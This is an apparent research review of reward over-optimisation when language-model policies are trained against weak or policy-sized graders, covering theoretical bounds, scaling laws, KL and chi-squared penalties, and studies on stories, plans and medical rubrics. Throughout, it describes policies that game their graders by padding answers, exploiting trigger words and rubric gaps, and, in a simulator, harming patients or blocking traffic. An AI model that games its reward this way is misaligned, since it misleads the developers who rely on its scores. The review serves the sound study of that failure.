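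$$G_{\text{exp}} \ge r\,G_{\text{pr}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)(\chi^2 - G_{\text{pr}}^2)}$$

For the fully optimised policy, this gives exactly −1.71. No worse result was possible with that correlation, grader gain and distance.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves the first bound in the same way, assuming the starting policy could have written everything the trained policy writes. Its version also covers agents that act over many steps. For these agents, chi-squared compares how often the starting and trained policies reach each situation and take each action there.

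They also show that the guarantee never exceeds $\frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}}{r}$ times the square root of chi-squared. This factor is 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.70 for one of 0.94, so a weak correlation gives a weak guarantee even though the bound divides by $r$. For any correlation between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which the guarantee never rises above zero although some policy improves both scores, so a developer without a guarantee may still get a real improvement.

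In one of their experiments, a policy in a traffic simulator was trained to raise average speed, which goes with shorter journeys as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. The policy made its cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely but the cars waiting behind the blockage never got on. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under ordinary driving contained no information about it.

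The guarantee quickly becomes too weak to be useful as texts get longer. Suppose training changes the choice of each token slightly, by a chi-squared of 0.01. Over 1,300 tokens, roughly a 1,000-word story, these changes compound to a chi-squared of more than 400,000. At a correlation of 0.5, the bound would then guarantee nothing unless the grader's gain exceeded 550 standard deviations.

Much of that movement is harmless, such as a new habit of naming the hero Elena. The bound still holds if chi-squared counts only changes in how often each pair of scores occurs, which gives a much smaller number. But calculating that number would require the expert to score the new outputs, and those scores would show the expert's gain directly. The bound explains why a correlation becomes less useful as the policy moves, but it isn't a practical test of whether a run is safe.

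### Random, systematic and high-score errors

Two graders with the same correlation can produce very different policies, because the remainder $e$ can come from different kinds of error.

Gupta and Joshi call a grading error random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on the question or anything else about the answer. The policy cannot learn to trigger such errors. In one experiment they describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Its score on the MATH-500 test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. However, policies differ in how much random error they tolerate, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

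A systematic error depends on some property of the output, so the policy can learn to produce that property. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic tasks in which researchers made the checker accept wrong answers that contained a trigger word. With the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. With the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger before training and how much reward the trigger brought.

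A correlation measured on the policy's current outputs can miss a systematic error. Suppose the policy's stories are between 900 and 1,100 words long, with every length equally likely, and the grader adds one point for every 50 words. The expert doesn't care about length within that range. If the stories' real quality has a standard deviation of 6 points and the grader makes no other errors, the correlation is 0.98. But if the policy learns to pad its stories to 3,000 words, the same bias per word raises the average bonus by 40 points.

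Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a simple model in *Chasing the Tail* to show that errors confined to high scores are the most dangerous for a long run. In this model, the expert's scores for the starting policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The grader's scores have the same distribution and depend only on the expert's score, but the grader may rank the outputs differently.

Training maximises the grader's average score minus $\beta$ times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, another measure of how far the policy has moved. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If $q(u)$ is the expert's score for an output that the grader scores $u$, the expert's average after training is

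$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

This is a weighted average of the expert's scores, and the weights grow exponentially with the grader's score. The weaker the penalty, the more the result depends on the outputs the grader ranks near the top.

The formula allows a direct comparison of two graders. One ranks the worse half of the outputs in reverse order and the better half correctly, and the other does the opposite. Both have a correlation of exactly 0.75 with the expert. The table gives the expert's average score as the policy moves further from its start:

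| KL divergence | Perfect grader | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

At a KL divergence of 0.15, the two graders look about equally good. At 3.6, one grader has produced a nearly perfect policy, while the other's policy has lost almost all its gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough, and that ranking just the top 10% correctly brings the policy close to the optimum at moderate KL divergences.

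This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that outputs of equal quality always get equal grader scores, which rules out a bias towards long stories. The weights also depend on the grader's scores, not the expert's. A grader could rank the best 10% of outputs in the right order and still score a terrible output above them all, as in the 100-output example. To test a grader's top scores, the developer should have the expert review the outputs the grader scored highest, not only the ones the expert likes best.

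The evidence from real graders fits the model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and checked how often scoring with them matched GPT-4.1's own preference between two answers. The rubrics matched it on 66.2% of pairs from a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but on only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as mistakes, so the lower figure means that the rubrics often couldn't separate two good answers, not that they did worse than chance.

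They then revised each rubric after comparing two answers from either a very strong model or a good one. Rubrics revised with the very strong model's answers were 3.6 percentage points more accurate on the high-quality pairs and 1.2 points less accurate on the low-quality pairs. Policies trained with these rubrics beat Qwen3-8B more often in all four comparisons, for example 26.5% of the time instead of 22.4% on medical questions. This supports the claim that accuracy on high-quality answers matters more, although GPT-4.1 also judged the results.

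### What the theorems prove

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) gives general results on when a learned reward with a small measured error can still lead to a bad policy. The paper defines error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards on some set of data, as a fraction of the true reward's range, and failure as *regret*, how far the policy falls short of the best possible one.

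They prove that if the data give every possible situation and action some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed error, however small, there are data on which a reward function stays within that error and still has an optimal policy with high regret. This can happen whenever some bad policy does only things that are rarer in the data than the permitted error.

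In the simplest case, each prompt gets a single output, and a bad policy's outputs make up less than 2% of the data. If the grader gives those outputs the top score and matches the expert on all the others, its average error is below 2% of the score range, yet the bad policy maximises its score. In the 100-output example, the grader's scores differ from the expert's by 1.98 points on average, or 2% of the range, and the policy that maximises the grader's score has the highest possible regret.

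The reassuring result is of little use for text. If the rarest output has probability $p$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on any single output is at most $\varepsilon / p$, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon / p$. With 100 equally likely outputs, this bound guarantees regret of no more than 10% of the range only if the average error is at most 0.05%. Any particular 1,000-word story is so improbable that no measurable error would be low enough. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar failures can still occur when training penalizes moving away from the starting policy.

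In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how such a penalty works when the grader can make extremely large errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They write the grader's reward as the true value plus an error and ask whether the reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

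If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true value is not heavy-tailed, these policies' average true value approaches a level no higher than the starting policy's as the KL divergence shrinks to zero. This holds even if the error depends on the true value.

A policy can raise its average reward by very occasionally producing outputs with extreme reward errors. Suppose errors above $t$ have probability $1/t^2$. A policy that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand gains at least about one point of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.006. It could gain as much from errors above a million with a KL divergence of about 0.00001. If errors are normally distributed, the same gain requires more KL divergence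 as the errors get larger.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the average true value of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The proof assumes that the true value and the error are independent, that neither is heavy-tailed, that the true value has no upper limit, and that the grader's reward has a continuous distribution. They acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. With stories, for example, a style that raises the grader's score may well make the story worse.

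Neither result fits a policy-sized grader very well. A score between 0 and 100 cannot have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But a bound doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. The grader in the 100-output example never gives more than 100 points and still leads the policy to the worst output. The positive result doesn't apply either, because the expert's scores also have an upper limit.

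### Measurements of over-optimisation

The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, optimised policies against other reward models, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its start. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

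$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data, and this $\beta$ is not a penalty weight. The curve rises to a peak, which can be found by setting its slope to zero, and then falls. The gain is gone once $d$ reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Reinforcement learning also used more KL divergence than choosing the best of $n$ outputs, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it.

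*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the result to direct preference optimisation and similar methods. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the same curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

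*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) now proposes a different law, which also takes the amount of training data into account. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the comparisons, and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, performance was roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives tried. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further from the starting policy brings no more improvement. Because this limit is logarithmic, doubling it requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

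A developer can't read a safe stopping point directly off these curves. Their constants are specific to the reward models studied and the data used to train them, whereas a zero-shot grader has no training comparisons to count. It also has the policy's blind spots, which a separately trained reward model may not share. The curves are better evidence that most of the benefit generally comes early than of where over-optimisation begins in a new setup.

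### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

An obvious reply is that the developer can prevent all this by penalising the policy for moving too far. The reply is partly right. In the 100-output example, suppose the policy maximises the grader's average score minus a weight times the KL divergence:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Grader's average score | Expert's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66 | 65 |
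| 9.5 | 91 | 82 |
| 1 | 99 | 37 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 |

A well-chosen penalty turns a very bad result into an improvement of more than 30 points. But a developer who relied only on the grader's scores would choose the lightest penalty. To find the right weight, the developer needs expert scores for the trained policies, and those are in short supply.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar benefit in language-model training. They used a large reward model as the expert and a smaller one as the grader. The starting policy had an expert reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians of five runs at the best weight for each penalty, so they show what is possible when the developer knows which weight to choose.

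This is compatible with the finding of Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in gold score at a given KL divergence, because the two studies made different comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues compared a penalised policy with one that had moved much too far from its starting point, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same distance from the start. Both results make sense if a KL penalty works mainly by limiting how far the policy moves. A developer who stopped an unpenalised run at the right moment might do just as well.

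The chi-squared penalty has better theoretical support because it reacts much more strongly than the KL divergence when the policy makes a very rare output more common. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence but 100 to chi-squared. The bound also suggests a weight of $\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the grader's scores on the starting policy. The developer multiplies this weight by the square root of chi-squared and subtracts the result from the grader's average reward. The weight is 0.87 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.34 for one of 0.94.

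For agents that act over many steps, a penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the grader's reward put too much weight on cost. A policy could push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range by giving slightly less insulin each time, which barely changed its individual choices. Training with a KL penalty on individual choices left the true reward slightly below the starting policy's. A chi-squared penalty on changes in how often the policy reached each situation and took each action there recovered about 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. A policy that writes one story per prompt doesn't have this problem, but one that uses tools over many turns might.

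All these penalties discourage good changes along with bad ones. If the best plans use a design that the starting policy almost never proposes, a chi-squared penalty penalizes that design as heavily as an equally rare trick for exploiting the grader. This does the most harm when the starting policy is weak, because a weak policy needs to change most.

Penalties also make random errors more harmful. The errors weaken the push towards better outputs but not the pull back to the starting policy, so training settles closer to where it began instead of just taking longer. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, in which random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Part of that loss may come from the training setup, which left out the usual clipping of updates. A developer who adds a penalty therefore has more reason to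 average several gradings per output.

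## Results of training against weak and policy-sized graders

Policy-sized graders have produced very different results in training runs. In one study, a policy achieved only 8% of the improvement that expert rewards would have brought. In another, a policy that graded itself more than tripled its score on a medical benchmark. Two further studies, both from Scale AI, used graders that were not copies of the policy. One of them compared a weak grader with a strong one in otherwise identical runs.

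### Stories and experiment plans

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert model's scores. They trained the story policy on 500 suggested topics and tested it on 150 others. They trained the plan policy on about 300 proposals from two research fellowships and tested it on 60 others. After roughly 100,000 outputs, the average score the expert gave had risen by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Further training made the policies produce nearly the same output every time, so Ye and Benton stopped the runs manually and took the score at that point as the ceiling.

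They then trained the same starting policies on scores from the policy-sized grader, which used the expert's grading prompt unchanged. For comparison, they also used an automatic method to rewrite the policy's instructions in response to the expert's feedback, without training the policy.

| | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from training on expert rewards | 39 points | 18 points |
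| Gain from training on the policy-sized grader | about 3 points | about 7 points |
| Performance gap recovered by that training | 8% | 39% |
| Performance gap recovered by rewriting the instructions | 0% | 25% |

Both training results depended on the expert model, which evaluated the policy every 50 to 100 updates. Ye and Benton stopped training when the policy's score began to fall and reported the checkpoint from before the fall. Over-optimisation began within a few hundred updates, so a developer who trained for longer without these checks would have ended up with a worse policy. One run's stopping point does not reliably predict the next run's, even when only the random seed differs. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, which makes it important not to stop late.

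The checks take expert time. In the later experiments, each check took about 100 expert scores. At that rate, checking every 50 updates for 400 updates takes 800 scores, or more than 130 hours for a human expert who spends ten minutes on each story.

The 3-point gain for stories is also imprecise. If the expert's scores for stories on different topics have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the expert grades one story per topic, the difference between two averages over 150 stories has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The true share recovered could then be from about 2% to 14%, and variation between training runs would widen this range.

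Part of the difference between 8% and 39% comes from the ceilings. If expert rewards had raised the plans by 39 points too, the same 7-point gain would have counted as 18%. The rest may be due to the graders, since Haiku 4.5 is a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. But the task, the expert and the grading prompt also changed, so the two results don't show which change mattered.

The falling correlation between the two graders did not reliably show when to stop training. In one story run, Ye and Benton rewrote the grader's rubric several times using new expert feedback. In the later rounds, a developer who waited for the correlation to reach zero would sometimes have stopped too late.

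### Medical answers graded by the policy itself

Ye and colleagues at Ant Group obtained a much larger gain. They trained Qwen3-32B for about 1,250 updates on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations, then tested it on the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers. The model scored 0.147 before this training. Training with a frozen copy of the model as the grader raised the score to 0.446, and training with the current policy as the grader raised it to 0.486 or 0.500, depending on the grading temperature. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.32 and GPT-5 0.462.

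The run with a grading temperature of 1.0 reached 0.500, and the run with a grading temperature of 0.6 reached 0.486. This gap could easily be chance, since temperature had made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a grader. The gain from 0.147 is far too large to be chance. It also can't be due to the policy grading itself leniently, because GPT-4.1, which is much stricter, graded every answer.

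However, the test closely resembled the training. Both used conversations from the same benchmark and the same kind of physician-written criteria, and GPT-4.1 graded the test with the same template as the training grader. Because the policy was trained on the kind of criteria that determined its test score, the comparison with GPT-5 is less impressive than it looks. A physician reading the answers without a checklist might not have seen as large an improvement.

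The answers also became much longer, reaching the limit of 6,144 tokens after 700 to 800 updates. The score kept rising afterwards, so length can't explain the whole gain. The policy improved most in completeness and responding to clues about the user's situation. Communication quality fell as the answers became less concise and harder to read.

One published example shows how this can happen. A user with no doctor nearby asks in French whether a tetanus booster is urgent, having heard that people need one every 5 years or every 10. The original model answers in four short numbered sections and a summary. The trained model writes 15 numbered sections and sums up its advice four times. The longer answer scores 14 points higher on the physicians' criteria. It earns 8 points for taking account of where the user lives and avoids a 6-point penalty for giving advice about injuries without naming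 the country where it applies. Both are real improvements, but a worried reader might prefer the shorter answer.

Goel and colleagues used a similar kind of training, in which a policy wrote research plans and a frozen copy of it graded them. Machine-learning researchers spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals, and found them sounder and more likely to lead to good results. A group of frontier models also scored the trained policies' plans 12 to 22% higher, in relative terms, on goals from medical papers and recent preprints.

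This is good evidence that a policy-sized grader can produce improvements that people notice. But a 70% preference may reflect a gain no larger than the 7 points that Ye and Benton measured for their plans. If each policy's plans for a given proposal have a standard deviation of 10 points, a policy whose plans average 7 points higher wins about 69% of comparisons. Goel and colleagues had no policy trained on expert rewards to compare with, so their result doesn't show how much of the possible improvement they obtained.

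### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. Training made five passes through the prompts, with 16 answers per prompt and a small KL penalty. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a much more accurate open-weight model. GPT-4o-mini is a weak grader by current standards, but it is a different model from the policy.

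A *reference panel*, a group of stronger judges that evaluates a policy but never rewards it, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several possible graders with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained policy's answers. The figures are percentages of all verdicts, and false negatives make up the remainder:

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, medicine | False positives, science |
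|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts contain a good deal of information, even though the agreement figures make it look almost useless. If the panel marked 30% of the medical criteria as met, which is roughly in line with the untrained policy's score, a grader that marked every criterion as unmet would agree with the panel 70% of the time. Its Youden's $J$, which measures how much of the intended difference in reward remains after the grader's mistakes, would be 0. Under the same assumption, $J$ would be 0.44 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts.

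#### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can come from better answers or from more grading errors. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues saved the policy every 25 updates and looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. A criterion is *newly credited* if the grader passes the policy's current answer on it but failed the answer from the checkpoint before. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

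$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose GPT-4o-mini passes 200 equally weighted criteria that it failed 25 updates earlier. If all three panel members reject 80 of them, the exploitation rate is 40%.

On 300 test prompts per subject, the rate under GPT-4o-mini rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, the panel judged most of what the policy seemed to be learning to be wrong. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

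Under GPT-4o-mini, the increase in the false-credit rate is more informative than the rate itself. The policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so some criteria switch from failed to passed by chance, and a weak grader will often misjudge them. That may be why the rate was already 39% in the first 25 updates. The rate can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer. Both may have happened here, since the panel's reward levelled off while the training grader's reward kept rising. The estimate is conservative because a false credit counts only if all three judges reject the criterion.

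Larger policies did not have a lower exploitation rate. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training against GPT-4o-mini with 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies earned more reward from the panel.

#### The HealthBench curves

HealthBench gave a separate check on the medical runs, with other prompts, criteria from physicians, and GPT-4.1 as the grader. The table also gives the panel's reward, on the original kind of rubric, for the run against GPT-4o-mini:

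| Updates | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 350 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, trained on GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| HealthBench, trained on GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Panel's reward, trained on GPT-4o-mini | 0.246 | 0.332 | 0.365 | 0.369 | 0.379 | 0.360 |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked after 200 updates and had lost 19% of its HealthBench gain by update 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss in their text, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%.) The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader improved until update 350 and then kept nearly all of its gain.

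The weak grader was still useful. At its peak, the policy trained on it had made 75% of the largest gain made by the policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B. At update 450, it had made 62% of the other policy's gain at that point. These shares aren't directly comparable with the performance gap recovered in the story and plan tasks, because the ceiling here is training on GPT-OSS-120B rather than on the judge that evaluates the result. Each combination of policy and grader also had only one run.

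#### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four main runs in which the training grader newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The answers in the examples are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that the grader wrongly passes |
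|---|---|---|---|
| Giving full credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | Names two warning signs and says when to call an ambulance | Names the warning signs only |
| Reading in something unstated | 34.6% | States that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy | Tells pregnant readers to ask a doctor |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | Says that blood volume rises in pregnancy |

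GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three error types were almost the same for both graders. The proportions were also similar in medicine and science, and hardly changed during training. The policies therefore seem to have written more and more of the kind of text that both graders already accepted too easily, rather than discovering an unusual trick late in training. An answer that touches on many topics vaguely gives a grader more chances to make all three errors, and the medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B.

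#### Later runs with GPT-4o-mini

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with newer policies, and a much larger fall in science. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the ordinary runs, without the change to the reward that they propose:

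| Policy | HealthBench Hard: peak | Average over updates 400–600 | ResearchQA (science): peak | Average over updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

In medicine, Sonnet 4.6's score for Qwen3-8B's answers peaked at around update 240. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%, more than twice Sonnet 4.6's score for the same answers. In science, Sonnet 4.6's score had fallen to about 46% by update 600, nearly 22 points below its peak.

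By the later updates, GPT-4o-mini was giving Qwen3-8B 98% of the available credit on the medical training task and 95% on the science one. The rewards within a group must have been close together, and GRPO would have magnified any small differences, including random ones. This may have contributed to the decline, but Yang and colleagues emphasise a different cause. Many RubricHub criteria are generic, such as "uses clear language" or "well-organized", so a policy that finds an easy way to satisfy one of them can earn the credit on many prompts. They also found that Qwen3-8B's answers became more uniform and template-like late in training.

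### Why the results differ

Researchers have varied some of the likely causes one at a time, including the strength of the grader, whether it is frozen or changes with the policy, and whether it has task-specific criteria. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence because the tasks, models and judges all differ.

Grader strength matters. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the grader, and in medicine the run with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, improved for longer and ended higher than the run with GPT-4o-mini. The two graders did not differ very much in their agreement with human experts. On a separate set of answers, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts had a macro-F1 of 76.3 against medical experts and 74.5 against science experts, compared with about 80 in both subjects for GPT-OSS-120B.

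But the grader's strength can't explain all the results. Qwen3-32B trailed GPT-4.1 by a similar margin, about 4 points of macro-F1, on HealthBench's test of graders, yet Ye and colleagues got a large and lasting improvement by using it as the grader. They also trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on its own grades. Qwen3-32B then gave the trained model a score of 0.354 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 0.288 for its own answers before training. Qwen3-8B was presumably no better than Qwen3-32B before training, so it had probably improved a good deal. When Qwen3-8B graded stories, however, it recovered only 8% of the gap.

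Whether the grader was frozen or changed with the policy made less difference. In Ant Group's runs, a frozen copy brought a gain of 0.299, and letting the grader change with the policy added another 0.04 to 0.05, so freezing the grader is not enough to explain the poor result for stories. Nobody has run the same comparison on stories or plans, where a changing grader might also drift towards the policy's habits.

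Specific criteria are probably a large part of the explanation. Goel and colleagues varied what their grader received and found that the criteria for each research goal and the general guidelines both contributed to the improvement. Gunjal and colleagues likewise got better policies from a judge with a rubric than from one without. Neither experiment involved stories, so the evidence for stories is indirect. Physicians had already decided what each HealthBench answer should contain, so the grader only had to check whether it was there, whereas Qwen3-8B had one paragraph about the expert's taste and had to judge the rest itself. An incomplete medical answer is also easier to improve by adding things than a story is.

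Scale AI's runs show that separate criteria for each prompt don't prevent over-optimisation. Ye and Benton also tried writing a rubric for each story topic from a few of the expert's grades, which raised the expert's reward only slightly. Those rubrics relied on inferring an expert's taste from examples, whereas a HealthBench rubric can name the correct advice, so the poor result may be due more to the source of the criteria than to the use of criteria. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would train one policy on HealthBench twice with the same grader, once with the physicians' criteria and once with only an overall description of quality, and have physicians compare the answers.

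Researchers can also isolate a cause by introducing it deliberately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed in which researchers give the grader a known bias and study how it leads to reward hacking. This can show the effect of a particular bias during training, but not which biases Qwen3-8B has when grading short stories or whether physicians' criteria would have corrected them.

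Differences in how the studies measured success may also explain some of the difference in results. Ye and Benton asked the expert for an overall score, so a bloated or repetitive output could lose points even if it contained everything it should. Ant Group's test added up scores on separate criteria, many of which a longer answer is more likely to meet. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the two approaches can disagree even after training with the stronger grader. In their study, frontier judges that saw no rubric usually preferred the untrained policy's medical answers. No one has reported that comparison for Ant Group's policy, but the policy's weaker communication suggests that an overall score would show a smaller gain, though probably still a gain.

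Finally, the runs applied very different amounts of optimisation, and the number of updates is a poor measure of it. Scale AI's medical policy must have generated about 2,100 answers per update, based on the number of prompts, passes and updates, or roughly 420,000 by its HealthBench peak at update 200. Ant Group's policy generated only 160,000 answers over its entire run of 1,250 updates. The story policy generated only 64 stories per update and had passed its peak after perhaps 20,000 stories. Ant Group's run was therefore shorter than Scale AI's in answers but longer in updates, and it may have ended before over-optimisation could appear. A fairer comparison would plot the stronger judge's score against how far each policy had moved from its starting point, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models.

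## When the stronger grader or the rubric is wrong

Correlation with the expert grader's scores measures agreement with the expert, which is the same as quality only if the expert is right. In zero-shot use, both graders also follow the same prompt. If the prompt leaves something out, both sets of scores will probably miss it, and the graders can agree closely where both are wrong.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn. The rubric gives 20 points for each of five pieces of advice: cool the burn under running water, keep it there for 20 minutes, cover it loosely, take a painkiller if needed, and see a doctor if it blisters badly. No criterion covers false statements, such as advice to put butter on the burn. The table shows both graders' scores for four invented answers, along with the scores of a doctor who uses the same list but takes off 25 points for each false statement.

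| Answer | Required points made | False statements | Policy-sized grader | Expert grader | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The policy-sized grader makes one mistake, on answer A, and its scores correlate at 0.94 with the expert's. But the expert's scores correlate at −0.77 with the doctor's. Training on either grader's scores would make answers like D more common. A more accurate grader wouldn't help, because the expert already applies the rubric perfectly.

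Correcting the correlation for noise doesn't reveal the problem either. The biased grader in the earlier example of noisy scores had a corrected correlation of 0.71 with an unbiased expert. If the expert had the same bias, the corrected correlation would be 1, even though each grader's correlation with quality would still be 0.71.

An omission does the most harm when the grader has to answer true or false for each criterion, because it can't record a fault that isn't on the list. A model or human expert who gives one overall score can still mark a story down for a fault that the prompt doesn't mention. If the doctor had written the list of five points but graded by overall impression, answer D would have received a low mark, and the low correlation would have revealed the gap in the list.

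### The same judges with and without the rubric

In the Scale AI study, the reference panel received the same rubrics and instructions as the training grader, so the exploitation rate could reveal misapplied criteria but not missing ones. To look for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers without the rubric. Each model saw two answers to a medical question, one from the untrained policy and one from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two training graders. The model saw the answers in both orders and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

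The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, or 70%, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

| Rating without the rubric | Untrained policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
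| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

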